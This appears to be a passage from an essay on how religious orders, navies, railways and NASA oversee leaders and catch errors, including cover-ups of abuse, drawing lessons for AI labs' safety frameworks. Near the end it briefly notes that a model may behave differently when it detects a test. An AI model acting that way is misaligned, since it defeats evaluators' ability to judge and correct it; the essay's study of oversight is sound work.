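Benedictines still read the Rule in daily portions. Erie Benedictines' *Summoning The Community for Counsel* (2026) lists the chapter on counsel as the reading for January 17, so the community regularly hears that its superior has to keep the Rule in everything. An AI lab's safety framework can serve a similar purpose, since an engineer can cite it against an executive. But while an abbot cannot change the Rule, executives can usually rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to stop training.

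### Visitors from another abbey

An abbot who ignores Benedict's Rule may not worry much about answering to God for it. The Cistercians, who broke away in 1098 to follow the Rule more strictly, also made abbots answer to one another. Their constitution, the Charter of Charity (in English as OSB's *Charta Caritatis*), required the abbot of a founding abbey, or "mother-house", to visit each abbey it had founded every year or send a fellow abbot. The visitor corrected breaches of the Rule with the local abbot's advice, but could not interfere with the abbey's property without the consent of its abbot and monks.

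If the local abbot was himself at fault, the abbot of the mother-house warned him up to four times. If he neither reformed nor resigned, an assembly of abbots removed him. All the abbots also met once a year in a General Chapter, where they could reprimand one another.

The same procedure applied to the abbot of Cîteaux, the mother-house of the whole order. The abbots of four early daughter-houses inspected Cîteaux every year. If its abbot went astray, they gave him four warnings and could then have him deposed. While they dealt with him, the General Chapter met somewhere other than Cîteaux, so he could not host his own trial. He also could not change the rules when they were used against him, as Charles Dederich could when Synanon's members used the Game against him.

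*Cistercian administration* (The Cistercians in Yorkshire) describes how a visitor inspected an abbey. He asked about worship, diet, debts and the care of the sick, and each monk could speak to him in private. At the end the community heard his findings. A monk kept them on parchment and read them out again three times a year, which made remembering the abbey's faults a ritual.

Visitation also went wrong. Monks complained of visitors who were harsh or took bribes, and some abbots neglected the duty because they resented the travelling. In 1210 the General Chapter reprimanded Abbot John of Fountains, in Yorkshire, for sending two monks to inspect a daughter-house in Norway instead of going himself. Others accused the two monks of abusing their position. The chapter corrected this fault in its inspections two years later, when it accepted that the distance was too great and gave the task to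 the abbey of Alvastra.

The Cistercians were exempt from inspection by bishops, which most other monks had to accept, so their inspectors came from other houses in the order. An inspector could easily notice that an abbot was running up debts, but he was much less likely to question something that every Cistercian believed or to expose a scandal that would embarrass them all.

### Obedience and objection among the Jesuits

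In 1539 Ignatius of Loyola and his companions, the founders of the Jesuits, had to decide whether to vow obedience to one of their own number. Each prayed over the question without discussing it with the others. When they met, every man first stated all the disadvantages he had found. One said that obedience had a poor reputation among Christians because of the failings of people like themselves. Another feared that the pope would make them adopt an existing order's rule, which would keep them from the work they wanted to do. At a later meeting each man argued for the vow, and they adopted it unanimously. Because everyone had to argue both sides, nobody stood out as the dissenter.

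The Jesuits chose a demanding form of obedience. *Part VI* of the Society of Jesus' Constitutions calls on a Jesuit to let his superior direct him "as if he were a lifeless body". He should carry out a command, want what the superior wants, and come to believe that the command is right. The only exception is a command that would plainly involve sin.

By 1553 the Jesuits in Portugal had split over the replacement of their provincial, the head of the province, and about thirty had left. Ignatius wrote to those who remained, advising them to be quick to look for reasons to defend a superior's commands rather than reasons to disapprove of them (*Ignatius on Obedience*). Anyone who follows that advice diligently will be able to defend almost any order. Generations of Jesuits heard the letter read aloud monthly at meals. This ritual reinforced agreement, whereas the Cistercians' reading reminded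 the monks of their mistakes.

Yet the letter also allows a Jesuit who disagrees to put his case to his superior, if he has prayed and concluded that he should. The order calls this "representation". He must be ready, before and after he speaks, to accept whatever the superior decides as the better course. This condition may make objections easier to hear, since the superior has less reason to suspect a bid for power. But it also means that a Jesuit should try to stop believing his own warning if the superior rejects it. A Jesuit who followed Ignatius's instructions fully could hardly be the kind of persistent dissenter Yudkowsky wanted groups to keep.

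The order's current norms, also titled *Part VI*, give more room to conscience. A member "can, and sometimes should" present his own reasons. On important questions the norms encourage communal discernment, in which a community prays and talks together to work out what God wants, but the superior still makes the decision. If a member believes obeying would be wrong, he explains this to his superior and may appeal to a higher one. If that fails, both sides can agree to consult others privately, including people outside the order, but the advice is not binding. The superior then decides, taking the member's conscience into account. *Transformational Ethics* (2019) traces the emphasis on conscience and responsibility to a crisis of authority in the Catholic Church after the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s.

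The Jesuit Constitutions provide for a "collateral associate", an aide who helps a superior but does not owe him obedience and so can contradict him without breaking a vow. Even the superior general, who leads the whole order, has an official to admonish him, and an assembly of Jesuits can remove him for certain grave offences.

All these routes stay within the order unless a superior agrees otherwise. The norms forbid members to ask outsiders to plead with a superior on their behalf. Keeping complaints internal works if someone higher up is willing to act. If the highest superior is at fault, a Jesuit must rely on the assembly finding out.

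### The devil's advocate

For centuries the Catholic Church paid an official to argue against its own candidates for sainthood. His title was Promoter of the Faith, but people called him the devil's advocate. Pope Sixtus V made the post a formal office in 1587. When supporters proposed a candidate, the Promoter wrote out every objection he could find to the person's virtues and miracles. The supporters' lawyer had to answer these objections before the case could proceed.

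The Promoter did not have to believe his objections, and his colleagues had no reason to think him disloyal for raising them. Holding the post did not necessarily harm a career either. Prospero Lambertini held it for about twenty years from 1708 and later became Pope Benedict XIV.

Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that groups produced more and better solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. People may discount an objection when they know the speaker is only doing a job. But the Promoter had an advantage over the role-players in such experiments, because the process could not continue until someone answered him.

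In 1983 John Paul II replaced this courtroom contest with a process closer to historical research. An official called a relator now supervises a study of the candidate's life, which should include unfavorable evidence. The Promoter still exists, but he chairs the theologians who assess the study. A good historian may understand a life better than two lawyers arguing over it, but no official now has the job of trying to make the case fail.

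The increase in canonizations that critics of the reform cite is weak evidence that scrutiny declined. John Paul II canonized 482 people, compared with 98 by all the earlier popes of the twentieth century, but about 340 of the 482 belonged to three large groups of martyrs, from Korea, Vietnam and China. He also wanted saints from more parts of the world, and the reform reduced the number of miracles required. The Church can still choose to hear opponents. Before Mother Teresa's beatification in 2003, a step towards sainthood, it took testimony from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had written a scathing book about her. But under the old system it had to hear the case against every candidate, including those nobody in Rome wanted to doubt.

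### Nine centuries of abbeys

Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008), in *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, tried to measure how well monastic government works. They collected records of all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland, which had lasted an average of 604 years. They then left out the years before 1000, ignored temporary closures, and counted an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two. This gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years.

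| What happened to the foundation | Number | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Still open in 2008 | 25 | 287 |
| Closed by outside forces, such as the Reformation | 79 | 568 |
| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 540 |
| Closed through mismanagement | 20 | 387 |
| Became a church whose clergy could own property | 11 | 313 |
| Lost control, for example in a hostile takeover | 9 | 325 |

Rost and colleagues attribute only the last three rows to bad government, a total of 40 foundations, or about a quarter. That fraction depends heavily on the 79 foundations that outside forces closed, since nobody knows how many of those would later have failed on their own. Bad government ended more than half of the other 71. The causes were also hard to separate. Biburg, in Bavaria, closed in 1554 during the Reformation, but it had also run out of monks and had disciplinary and economic problems.

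Rost and colleagues give most of the credit to shared values, careful selection and the monks' say in decisions. Monks who have taken final vows elect the abbot and vote on major business, such as admitting a new member. Every four or five years, visitors from the congregation, the regional association of abbeys, interview the monks and check for abuses of authority. The researchers see these visits mainly as support, but important when an abbot and his monks enrich themselves together. They also warn that strong shared values can lead to groupthink and blind trust in a leader.

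Their data cannot show whether voice or visitation kept the abbeys going, because they did not compare abbeys with and without these features. A second paper, *A Monastic Perspective on Corporate Governance* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010), comes closer by comparing the abbots of a single Swiss abbey, Engelberg. It used historical chronicles to sort the abbots into good and poor leaders. Good abbots stayed in office for 19.4 years on average, and poor ones for 7.5. Outsiders had interfered in the choice of 67% of the poor abbots and 11% of the good ones.

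This suggests that monks choose better leaders than outside powers do, and that they can remove bad ones. But a chronicler may think well of an abbot partly because he lasted, and outsiders may have intervened mostly when the abbey was already in trouble. Removal could also be slow. Johannes Kummer, who lived lavishly at the abbey's expense, held office twice in the fifteenth century. Ulrich Stalder, whom the records describe as lazy and careless, lasted eleven years. It was the people of the valley who revolted against the abbey in 1488, a year before he left.

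Survival is no better a test of judgment for monasteries than for communes. Monks refounded the Bavarian abbey of Ettal in 1907, and it is one of the 25 foundations still open. In 2010 an investigator reported that monks there had brutally mistreated pupils for decades, until about 1990, and had sexually abused some of them. Two years before that report, Rost and colleagues had judged that problems of government seemed negligible in modern Benedictine monasteries. They had looked for mismanagement and self-enrichment, relying partly on press coverage and on a senior Swiss visitor who could not remember any such trouble.

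### The Legion of Christ

The Legion of Christ, a Catholic order that Marcial Maciel founded in Mexico in 1941, took obedience further than the Jesuits did. Its members added private vows to the usual ones. According to Spirit Daily's *Legionaries' "Private Vows" Abolished?* (2007), which relays a Mexican newspaper report, all Legionaries studying for the priesthood promised never to criticize their superiors. Catholic Online's *Legion of Christ Awaits Results* adds that they also had to report any colleague who broke this promise.

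Maciel was sexually abusing boys and young men in the order's care. In 2019 the Legion reported that 33 of its priests had abused 175 minors since 1941, and that Maciel had abused 60 of them.

The vows kept complaints from reaching the top and also made it hard for members to compare what they knew. A seminarian who suspected something could not safely ask a friend whether he had noticed it too, since the friend had promised to report him. Each victim could easily believe that he was the only one. In 2010 the Holy See said that most Legionaries had known nothing of Maciel's other life. That conclusion suited an order that wanted to continue, but it is plausible given how little members could safely discuss.

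Inspectors from outside failed as well. The Vatican suspended Maciel in 1956 and investigated him, but restored him in 1959. Several men who later accused him of abuse said that they had lied to the investigators to protect him. A statement in National Catholic Register's *Legion of Christ Recommits to Church After Vatican Action* confirms that formal accusations reached the Vatican again in 1998. Maciel publicly denied them in 2002. The Vatican did not tell him to withdraw to a life of prayer and penance until 2006.

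Maciel had also cultivated the people who were supposed to supervise him. Global Issues' *Pope Rewrites Epitaph for Legion of Christ Founder* (2010) cites the journalist Jason Berry, who reported that Maciel sent streams of money to Vatican officials to buy support and protection. The article lists Cardinal Angelo Sodano, the Vatican's secretary of state until 2006, among his key supporters.

Benedict XVI reportedly ordered an end to the private vows in 2007, though Catholic Online found that ordinary members seemed unaware of this. The order's leaders publicly apologized for Maciel's conduct in March 2010, two years after his death and, as CNA's *Legion Publicly Apologizes for its Founder* points out, nearly four years after the Vatican had acted against him. By then, five Vatican visitors had investigated the order. Vatican Radio's *Vatican Statement on Apostolic Visitation of Legionaries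 of Christ* (2010) reports that they worked independently, reached similar conclusions, and met many honest and talented members. These members had joined out of sincere devotion, and Maciel had used that devotion to protect himself.

### Ampleforth and Downside

The English Benedictine Congregation concealed abuse for decades even though it had Benedict's Rule, elected abbots and regular visitation, so such concealment is not confined to orders designed by a criminal, as the Legion was. The main evidence is the *Ampleforth and Downside (English Benedictine Congregation case study) Investigation Report* from the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA), an official body that examined institutions in England and Wales. The report covers two abbeys that ran boarding schools. Ten men, most of them monks, were convicted or cautioned for sexual offences involving children or pornography,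 and the inquiry thought the true scale of the abuse over 40 years was probably much greater.

At Ampleforth some of the abuse took place openly, in front of other boys, so noticing it was not the main difficulty. The monks' loyalties interfered with the response. IICSA found that both abbeys put the monks and their own reputations before the children, moved suspected abusers elsewhere to avoid scandal, and did not always warn the places that received them. Monks told the authorities as little as they could. Some parents also preferred to keep complaints quiet, either to protect the Church or to spare their children a police investigation.

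At Downside the abbot and the headmaster learned that a monk, Nicholas White, had abused a pupil. They let White stay at the school and later become the boy's housemaster. He continued to abuse the boy and abused another. Abbots also asked fellow monks with no relevant training to assess how dangerous a suspected abuser was, and these monks often excused the abuse as a single lapse. This resembles the protectiveness that Swann and his colleagues found in people strongly fused with their group.

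Visitation did not stop any of this, and IICSA gives several reasons. The abbot president, who leads the congregation, visited about every four years and usually interviewed the whole community. But he relied on its members to tell him about failures, mainly examined the monastery's spiritual life, and had no formal role in the schools. The congregation kept no central records, so when a monk moved, the new abbot learned only what the old one chose to tell him. The abbots elected the president from among themselves, so he came from outside the monastery but still had a stake in the congregation's reputation. Since 2013 he has had to commission an independent report on child protection at each monastery he visits.

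### Which safeguards made a difference

A rule that binds the superior seems to help when someone has the power to enforce it against him, as the four Cistercian abbots could against the abbot of Cîteaux. Having such a rule does not by itself separate the good cases from the bad ones, because the English abbots had promised to keep the same Rule as every other Benedictine. Consulting everyone is useful for honest mistakes, such as an unwise purchase, but much less useful when the superior is hiding something, since he chooses what to put before the meeting.

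The Legion differs most clearly from the other orders in how free its members were to complain. English monks could speak to a visitor, but that did not protect the boys, who were not members of the order and had no visitor of their own. The people who are harmed must be able to complain to someone who doesn't share the institution's interest in silence. In both scandals the visitors lacked candid informants, and in Maciel's case some of his supervisors may have taken his money. An AI lab that lets evaluators question its staff in private has copied the best part of Cistercian visitation, but it would still need to hear from people outside the company whom its models have harmed.

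These conclusions rest on a small, biased selection of cases. Rost and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of survivorship bias by including every abbey in their region, even those that had closed. But they chose the Benedictines, one of the oldest and most successful orders. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council told other orders to hold regular chapters and appoint visitors as the Cistercians did, so orders that later disappeared also had these practices, at least on paper. Few people look for management lessons in orders that disappeared, such as the Friars of the Sack, which another council suppressed in 1274.

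The failures are also a biased sample. Abbots who resigned quietly after a second warning, or who hid their crimes successfully, left no scandal for an inquiry to study. Around 2012 Leo Maidlow Davies, then Downside's headmaster, took several wheelbarrow loads of old files to the edge of the estate and burned them. IICSA could not establish exactly what they contained or why he burned them.

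## How high-reliability teams use ritual to catch errors

Visitors who inspected abbeys often looked for something a superior wanted to hide. On an aircraft carrier, the danger is more likely to be a mistake nobody has noticed, and the crew may have only seconds to catch it. Sailors, submarine builders and train drivers use procedures as fixed and repetitive as anything in a monastery to catch such mistakes. Most of these procedures direct attention to one particular hazard, which a chant or a speech about a mission usually does not.

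Research on high-reliability teams began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1980s. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts wanted to know how some organizations run dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. They came to call these high-reliability organizations. They started with flight operations on US Navy carriers, air traffic control and an electricity grid in California, and colleagues later studied Diablo Canyon, a Californian nuclear power plant.

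### Who may stop the work

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that people on aircraft carriers behaved as if rank mattered much less while planes were flying, although the formal hierarchy was steep and the researchers had expected a constant series of orders and salutes. Many of the crew were about 20 years old, almost all of them left within about forty months, and probably no single person knew every task. Even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to halt operations on seeing a danger, without asking anyone first. Superiors might criticize the decision later, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong and often publicly congratulated those who were right.

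This rule is unusual because it lets a sailor skip one of the four steps in safety judgment. The sailor has to notice the danger and speak up, but work on the deck stops before anyone in authority weighs the warning.

Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm told a story in 1995 about a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until someone found the tool. The next day the seaman received a commendation at a formal ceremony on deck, although losing the tool was presumably his own mistake. The ceremony showed everyone watching that they could be commended for reporting a similar mistake.

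Carrier crews also check one another constantly. When a plane lands, its tail hook catches a cable attached to an arresting engine below deck. Separate teams must set four of these engines by hand for the plane's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people may listen as others repeat the settings aloud. Experienced listeners hardly follow the words, but react at once to anything that doesn't fit the usual routine. By April 1987, the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 of these landings, requiring about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft due to a setting error.

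Authority shifts in air traffic control too. La Porte and Paula Consolini described in 1991 how controllers follow the formal hierarchy when traffic is light. When it gets heavy, colleagues of any rank gather around the busiest controller and point out possible conflicts. At Diablo Canyon, Paul Schulman found that departments held different ideas about how the plant worked and had to settle their differences before changing a procedure. Karl Weick and Roberts argued in 1993 that reliability on a flight deck depends on how carefully each person fits their actions to everyone else's, so a crew of skilled people can still become dangerous if they stop paying attention to each other.

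In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed this research into five habits. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarizes them for people who build or use AI:

- Preoccupation with failure: members study every near miss, and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify: they bring in people with different training, so that an odd event gets more than one explanation.
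- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always watches what the system is doing and asks whether its known inputs explain it.
- Commitment to resilience: teams practise improvising together, because some surprises will get past every precaution.
- Under-specified structures: people make the decisions that match their expertise, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. Later versions call this deference to expertise.

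Weick's earlier argument about shared premises explains how the last habit can work without chaos.

### The deck walk

Before flying begins on an aircraft carrier, sailors of all ranks line up across the deck and walk slowly along it, looking for loose bolts, rags and scraps of wire. A jet engine can fail if it sucks one in. The Navy calls this search a FOD walk, after "foreign object damage".

The walk would be useful even if it meant nothing to the crew, because it removes bolts that an engine could suck in. It may also remind them that small things matter and that officers will pick up litter too. Nobody appears to have measured whether it makes the crew more vigilant for the rest of the day. But an officer could easily test how well it works as a search by scattering a few marked bolts beforehand and counting how many the crew returns.

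A drill can also outlive its purpose. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about an inspecting officer who asked why a gun crew's routine included a certain step. Nobody knew until a veteran of the First World War recognized it as holding the horses. The story may be a legend, but reliable organizations probably keep some steps that no longer serve a purpose, and each one gets people used to following a routine without thinking about it.

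### SUBSAFE and the Thresher

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, combines a solemn yearly ritual with strict inspection. The Navy created it after the Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people on board. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told a congressional committee what the Navy thinks happened. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, provided this did not delay the ship. They found that 14% were substandard, a rate that implies more than 400 substandard joints across the submarine. One or more probably gave way. Spray from the flooding shut down the reactor, and ice seems to have blocked the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks.

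The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months. The programme is deliberately limited to keeping the sea out and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Workers must sign records of the materials, work and tests for every part that matters to SUBSAFE's purpose, and the Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. It will not certify work without them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

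Three independent offices take part in certification. A programme manager handles cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards, and a safety office audits the work. The manager presents the evidence to a certifying official with the other two present, and each of them can stop the process until someone resolves a problem. Duryea calls this "separation of powers" in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*. An engineer who doubts a weld can therefore raise the concern with someone who isn't responsible for the schedule.

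Staff also hear about the Thresher every year. In compulsory training they watch a film about it and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. Duryea notes that everyone from entry-level workers to three-star admirals must take awareness training every year and pass a test. On the anniversary in 2025, NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme, set a table in memory of the dead, rang a ship's bell and held a moment of silence (NAVSEA, 2025). Stefanie Link, a senior civilian official, told the audience that they must "speak loud enough to be heard if we see a problem". A year later a Navy office in Virginia dedicated a model of the submarine. *USS Thresher Legacy with Model Dedication* (Myles, 2026) quotes the office's leaders warning staff against "ignorance, arrogance, complacency, or denial".

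Unlike Ilya Sutskever's effigy, which represented an imagined failure, the Thresher ceremony concerns a real one. The Navy admits that its own specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures were deficient. People who attend the training also return to jobs where they must sign for specific parts, so they know what they are supposed to do about such failures.

The programme's record is impressive. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. It has since lost only the Scorpion, in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. The earlier figure includes some primitive boats, so the years after the Second World War are a fairer comparison. The Navy lost three submarines between 1945 and 1963, and at that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. Submarine design, navigation and the size of the fleet have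 changed too, but SUBSAFE very likely made some difference. Nobody can tell how much the ceremonies contributed, because the Navy has not tried the audits without them or compared shipyards that do and don't hold them.

Remembering the dead has not been enough to keep standards up. In the mid-1980s a senior review group found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat the standards as goals. Sullivan did not say when the annual training began, so the complacency may have come before it. The psychologist Reason (1997) warned that a bad accident can convert an organization to the "safety faith", but that such conversions are often short-lived. He thought a safety culture came mainly from shared practices that people build up gradually, which fits the Navy's reliance on signatures and audits.

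A submarine's crew can also lose its habits quickly. In February 2001 the Greeneville was showing civilian guests an emergency ascent, in which a submarine blows water out of its ballast tanks, when it surfaced under a Japanese fisheries training ship. Nine people on the ship died. The Thresher had failed to blow its tanks, but the Greeneville's equipment worked. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, the sonar operator and another technician did not question their captain's actions, although their jobs required it.

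### Pointing and calling

Japanese railway workers perform a small ritual many times a day. A driver approaching a signal looks at it, points at it with an outstretched arm and says aloud what it shows. The Japan Times' *JR gestures* (2008) repeats a story that the practice began in the early 1900s with Yasoichi Hori, a driver who was losing his sight and called out each signal so that his fireman could confirm it. The railways had put calling into a manual by 1913 and added pointing in the 1920s. Nishiue's *Pointing and Calling* dates the national railway's formal pointing requirement to 1970.

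Unlike most rituals, this one has error rates. In 1994 Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute had people do a simple task with different kinds of check. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare gives the results in a safety manual:

| Check | Errors per 100 actions |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 |
| Calling only | 1.00 |
| Pointing only | 0.75 |
| Pointing and calling | 0.38 |

Pointing and calling together reduced errors by 84%, compared with 58% for calling alone and 68% for pointing alone. If each removed errors independently of the other, the two together would leave about 0.32 errors per 100, close to the 0.38 that the institute found. Each half of the ritual therefore seems to contribute separately.

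Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996), in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”*, also found fewer errors when people pointed and called. But Shinohara, Naito and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes*, note that few studies had tested this widely used technique. In their experiment, 20 people judged pairs of digits by rules that kept changing. Pointing at the cue for each rule and calling it out made them faster but no more accurate, perhaps because they made few mistakes anyway. Shinohara and colleagues also warn that workers with many signals to check may become rushed and tired, which could cause new errors.

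*Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (Haga, 2007) investigated why pointing helps by tracking the eyes of 20 students as shapes appeared on a screen. The gaze of those who pointed reached the shape 95.7% of the time, compared with 75.2% for those who kept still, and it stayed there longer. On the last trial, the shape was a triangle with an unexpected gap at one corner. Three of the ten students who pointed noticed the gap, as did two of the ten who kept still. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a real benefit, but it gives no reason to think that pointing at an expected thing helps people notice an unexpected one.

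Workers also have to keep using the ritual outside the laboratory. For the master's thesis *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, 濵口 (2021) watched workers on building sites in Osaka do 70 tasks that called for pointing and calling, and saw nobody use it. All the workers surveyed knew the technique, and about 70% had been trained in it. As reasons for not using it, they cited embarrassment less often than being in a hurry, the job being short or others not doing it. Six weeks after new training, with 濵口 visiting regularly to observe and coach, workers used it for about 90% of tasks. Two weeks after the trial ended, the figure was about 60%. Workers' own reports showed no significant improvement, so the higher figures may partly reflect the observer's presence.

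Nishiue, a former train conductor, thought during training that the gestures were just for show. Soon after starting to work alone, Nishiue skipped calling out the departure time and signalled a train to leave a minute early, but the driver caught the mistake. A second person checking separately offers some protection when the first skips the ritual. Repeating a spoken message back works on a similar principle, and it halved communication errors in an experiment by Nakamura, Kitamura and colleagues (*Prevent Communication Error By Talk-Back and Confirmation-Talk*, 2019).

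A railway can train its drivers to catch errors and still make them afraid to admit their own. In April 2005 a train took a curve near Amagasaki much too fast and derailed, killing the driver and 106 passengers. A few minutes earlier the driver had overrun a station and asked the conductor to understate the distance. Investigators concluded that the conductor's radio report of the overrun probably distracted him, and that he feared the humiliating retraining his company gave drivers who made mistakes.

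The ministry's manual also describes group rituals, such as pointing at a slogan and chanting it together, or stacking hands before starting work. Their purpose is solidarity, which the manual distinguishes from the purpose of pointing and calling. The synchrony experiments suggest that a company should respect this distinction. Chanting together may make people less likely to share what they know, while a driver calling out a signal alone is under no pressure to agree with anyone.

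### The iron ring

Canadian engineers have a ritual that binds them to a standard instead of a task. H.E.T. Haultain, a professor in Toronto, asked Rudyard Kipling to write it in 1922, and engineers held the first ceremony in Montreal in 1925. Participants promise, among other things, not to let bad workmanship or faulty material pass. They receive a plain ring to wear on the little finger of their working hand, where it touches the paper as they draw. According to a popular but false story, the first rings came from the wreckage of the Quebec Bridge, which killed 75 workers when it collapsed in 1907.

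No published study appears to have measured whether the ring makes engineers more careful or more willing to report a fault. Comparing engineers with and without the ring would be a hard way to find out, since most Canadian graduates take part and those who don't may differ in other ways. Evidence on moral reminders in general is discouraging. A 2008 experiment found that students cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but a 2018 replication across many laboratories found no such effect. The ring may still matter to an engineer who has to refuse a manager's request and wants to feel backed by the profession.

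### Challenger and Columbia

NASA had formal reviews, talented engineers and a strong sense of mission, and it still lost two space shuttles to problems it had known about for years. Challenger broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings should have sealed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the Challenger disaster and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. Under the original design, hot gas should never have damaged the O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster joints. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage, concluded that a safety margin remained, and presented this conclusion at the reviews that certified each flight. Later flights brought worse erosion, and then gas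 got past the first ring. Each time, the engineers compared the new damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. In her account, almost everyone was following the rules, and the reviews turned a series of uncertain judgments into an official finding that the risk was acceptable.

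The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because of the cold. NASA managers attacked their evidence as inconclusive. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. The full record, which included undamaged flights, showed that all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included the four coldest. In a private discussion, one Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection.

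Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return on February 1, 2003, killing seven more astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that shuttle tanks had shed foam on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures, although the design requirements did not allow it. Because shuttles had returned safely despite losing foam, managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The board judged that NASA's culture and organization had contributed as much to the accident as the foam.

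While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers wanted evidence of a serious problem before requesting the pictures, but the engineers needed them to find out whether there was one. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted but never sent an email reminding colleagues of the NASA posters that read "If it's not safe, say so". He had evidently taken in the posters' message, but they gave him no way to overrule the people who had refused.

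Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) report in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that before the accident, NASA also gave staff daily reminders of the schedule through screensavers that counted down to the launch of a part for the International Space Station. Exceptions also stop drawing much attention when there are thousands of them. The paper reports that more than 3,000 waivers allowed the shuttle to fly with unresolved problems, in a system whose most critical components numbered just over 4,000.

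The investigators compared NASA with SUBSAFE and recommended an independent authority over technical requirements and waivers. NASA already knew how the Navy did this, because the two had begun exchanging practices in August 2002, about six months before Columbia was lost.

### Whether the researchers picked winners

Perrow, who believed that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, thought the Berkeley group had made reliability look easier than it is. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, so he expected the evidence to favor the Berkeley group, but he found a series of alarming near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage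 alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

Sagan concluded that a good safety record can hide a lot of luck. Organizations also have political reasons not to learn from near misses, because reports of them embarrass commanders, damage careers and threaten budgets. He thought intense loyalty and military discipline could make this worse by encouraging secrecy. Researchers who choose to study organizations for their good records, and depend on them for access, may not hear about their failures.

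The carrier study itself gives some support for this. Crews did not have to report a wrong setting on the arresting gear if someone corrected it in time, so there was no record of how often that happened. For the number of serious errors across the whole fleet, Rochlin and colleagues relied on experienced crew members, who guessed six or seven in twenty years. The researchers also described the Navy as a "can-do" organization that was reluctant to admit it was not ready.

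La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that critics had misread them. They had looked for operations that existing theory expected to fail, to learn how people kept them working. They had not claimed that accidents were avoidable everywhere, or that anyone who copied the habits would be safe. This is a fair defence of their aim, because a few cases can show that something is possible. But without a comparison group of accident-prone carriers, nobody can say which habits prevent accidents, and consultants who sell all five as a recipe go well beyond the evidence.

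Dulac and colleagues make the more damaging objection that the operations in these studies were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep planes miles apart, so they have time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather. La Porte and Consolini themselves had written that such organizations work with "nearly full knowledge" of their technology. The shuttle's engineers never had that knowledge, and they still understood foam poorly after two decades.

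However, Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic about preventing accidents. He had concentrated on redundancy, which can cause accidents of its own. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, added to a reactor in Michigan for safety, broke loose, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. Instead, engineers can often remove a hazard or simplify a system so that one failure does not spread.

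### How far this carries over to AI labs

Carrier crews perform the same operation many times and usually find out within seconds whether it worked. AI labs release major models a few times a year, and a dangerous flaw may take months to appear. In this respect, labs are closer to the shuttle programme, which had completed 24 flights before Challenger. After those 24 successes, the chance of disaster on each flight could still have been as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. A lab that has released 24 models without a catastrophe can conclude equally little from that record alone, and each new model differs from the last far more than one shuttle flight did from another.

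The hazards in AI labs are also harder to name. Unlike a bolt on a deck, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A team could check for every danger on its list and still miss the one that matters, much as Haga's students pointed at a triangle without noticing the gap.

These differences can be exaggerated. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that people wrongly think AI is so alien that they must invent safety from scratch, when past disasters mostly involved dangers that someone already knew about. This is a good argument about how organizations fail, since managers can wear down an objection or accept last month's odd result as normal whatever the technology. It is less convincing about how to succeed, because the carriers' methods depended on knowing what normal operation looked like.

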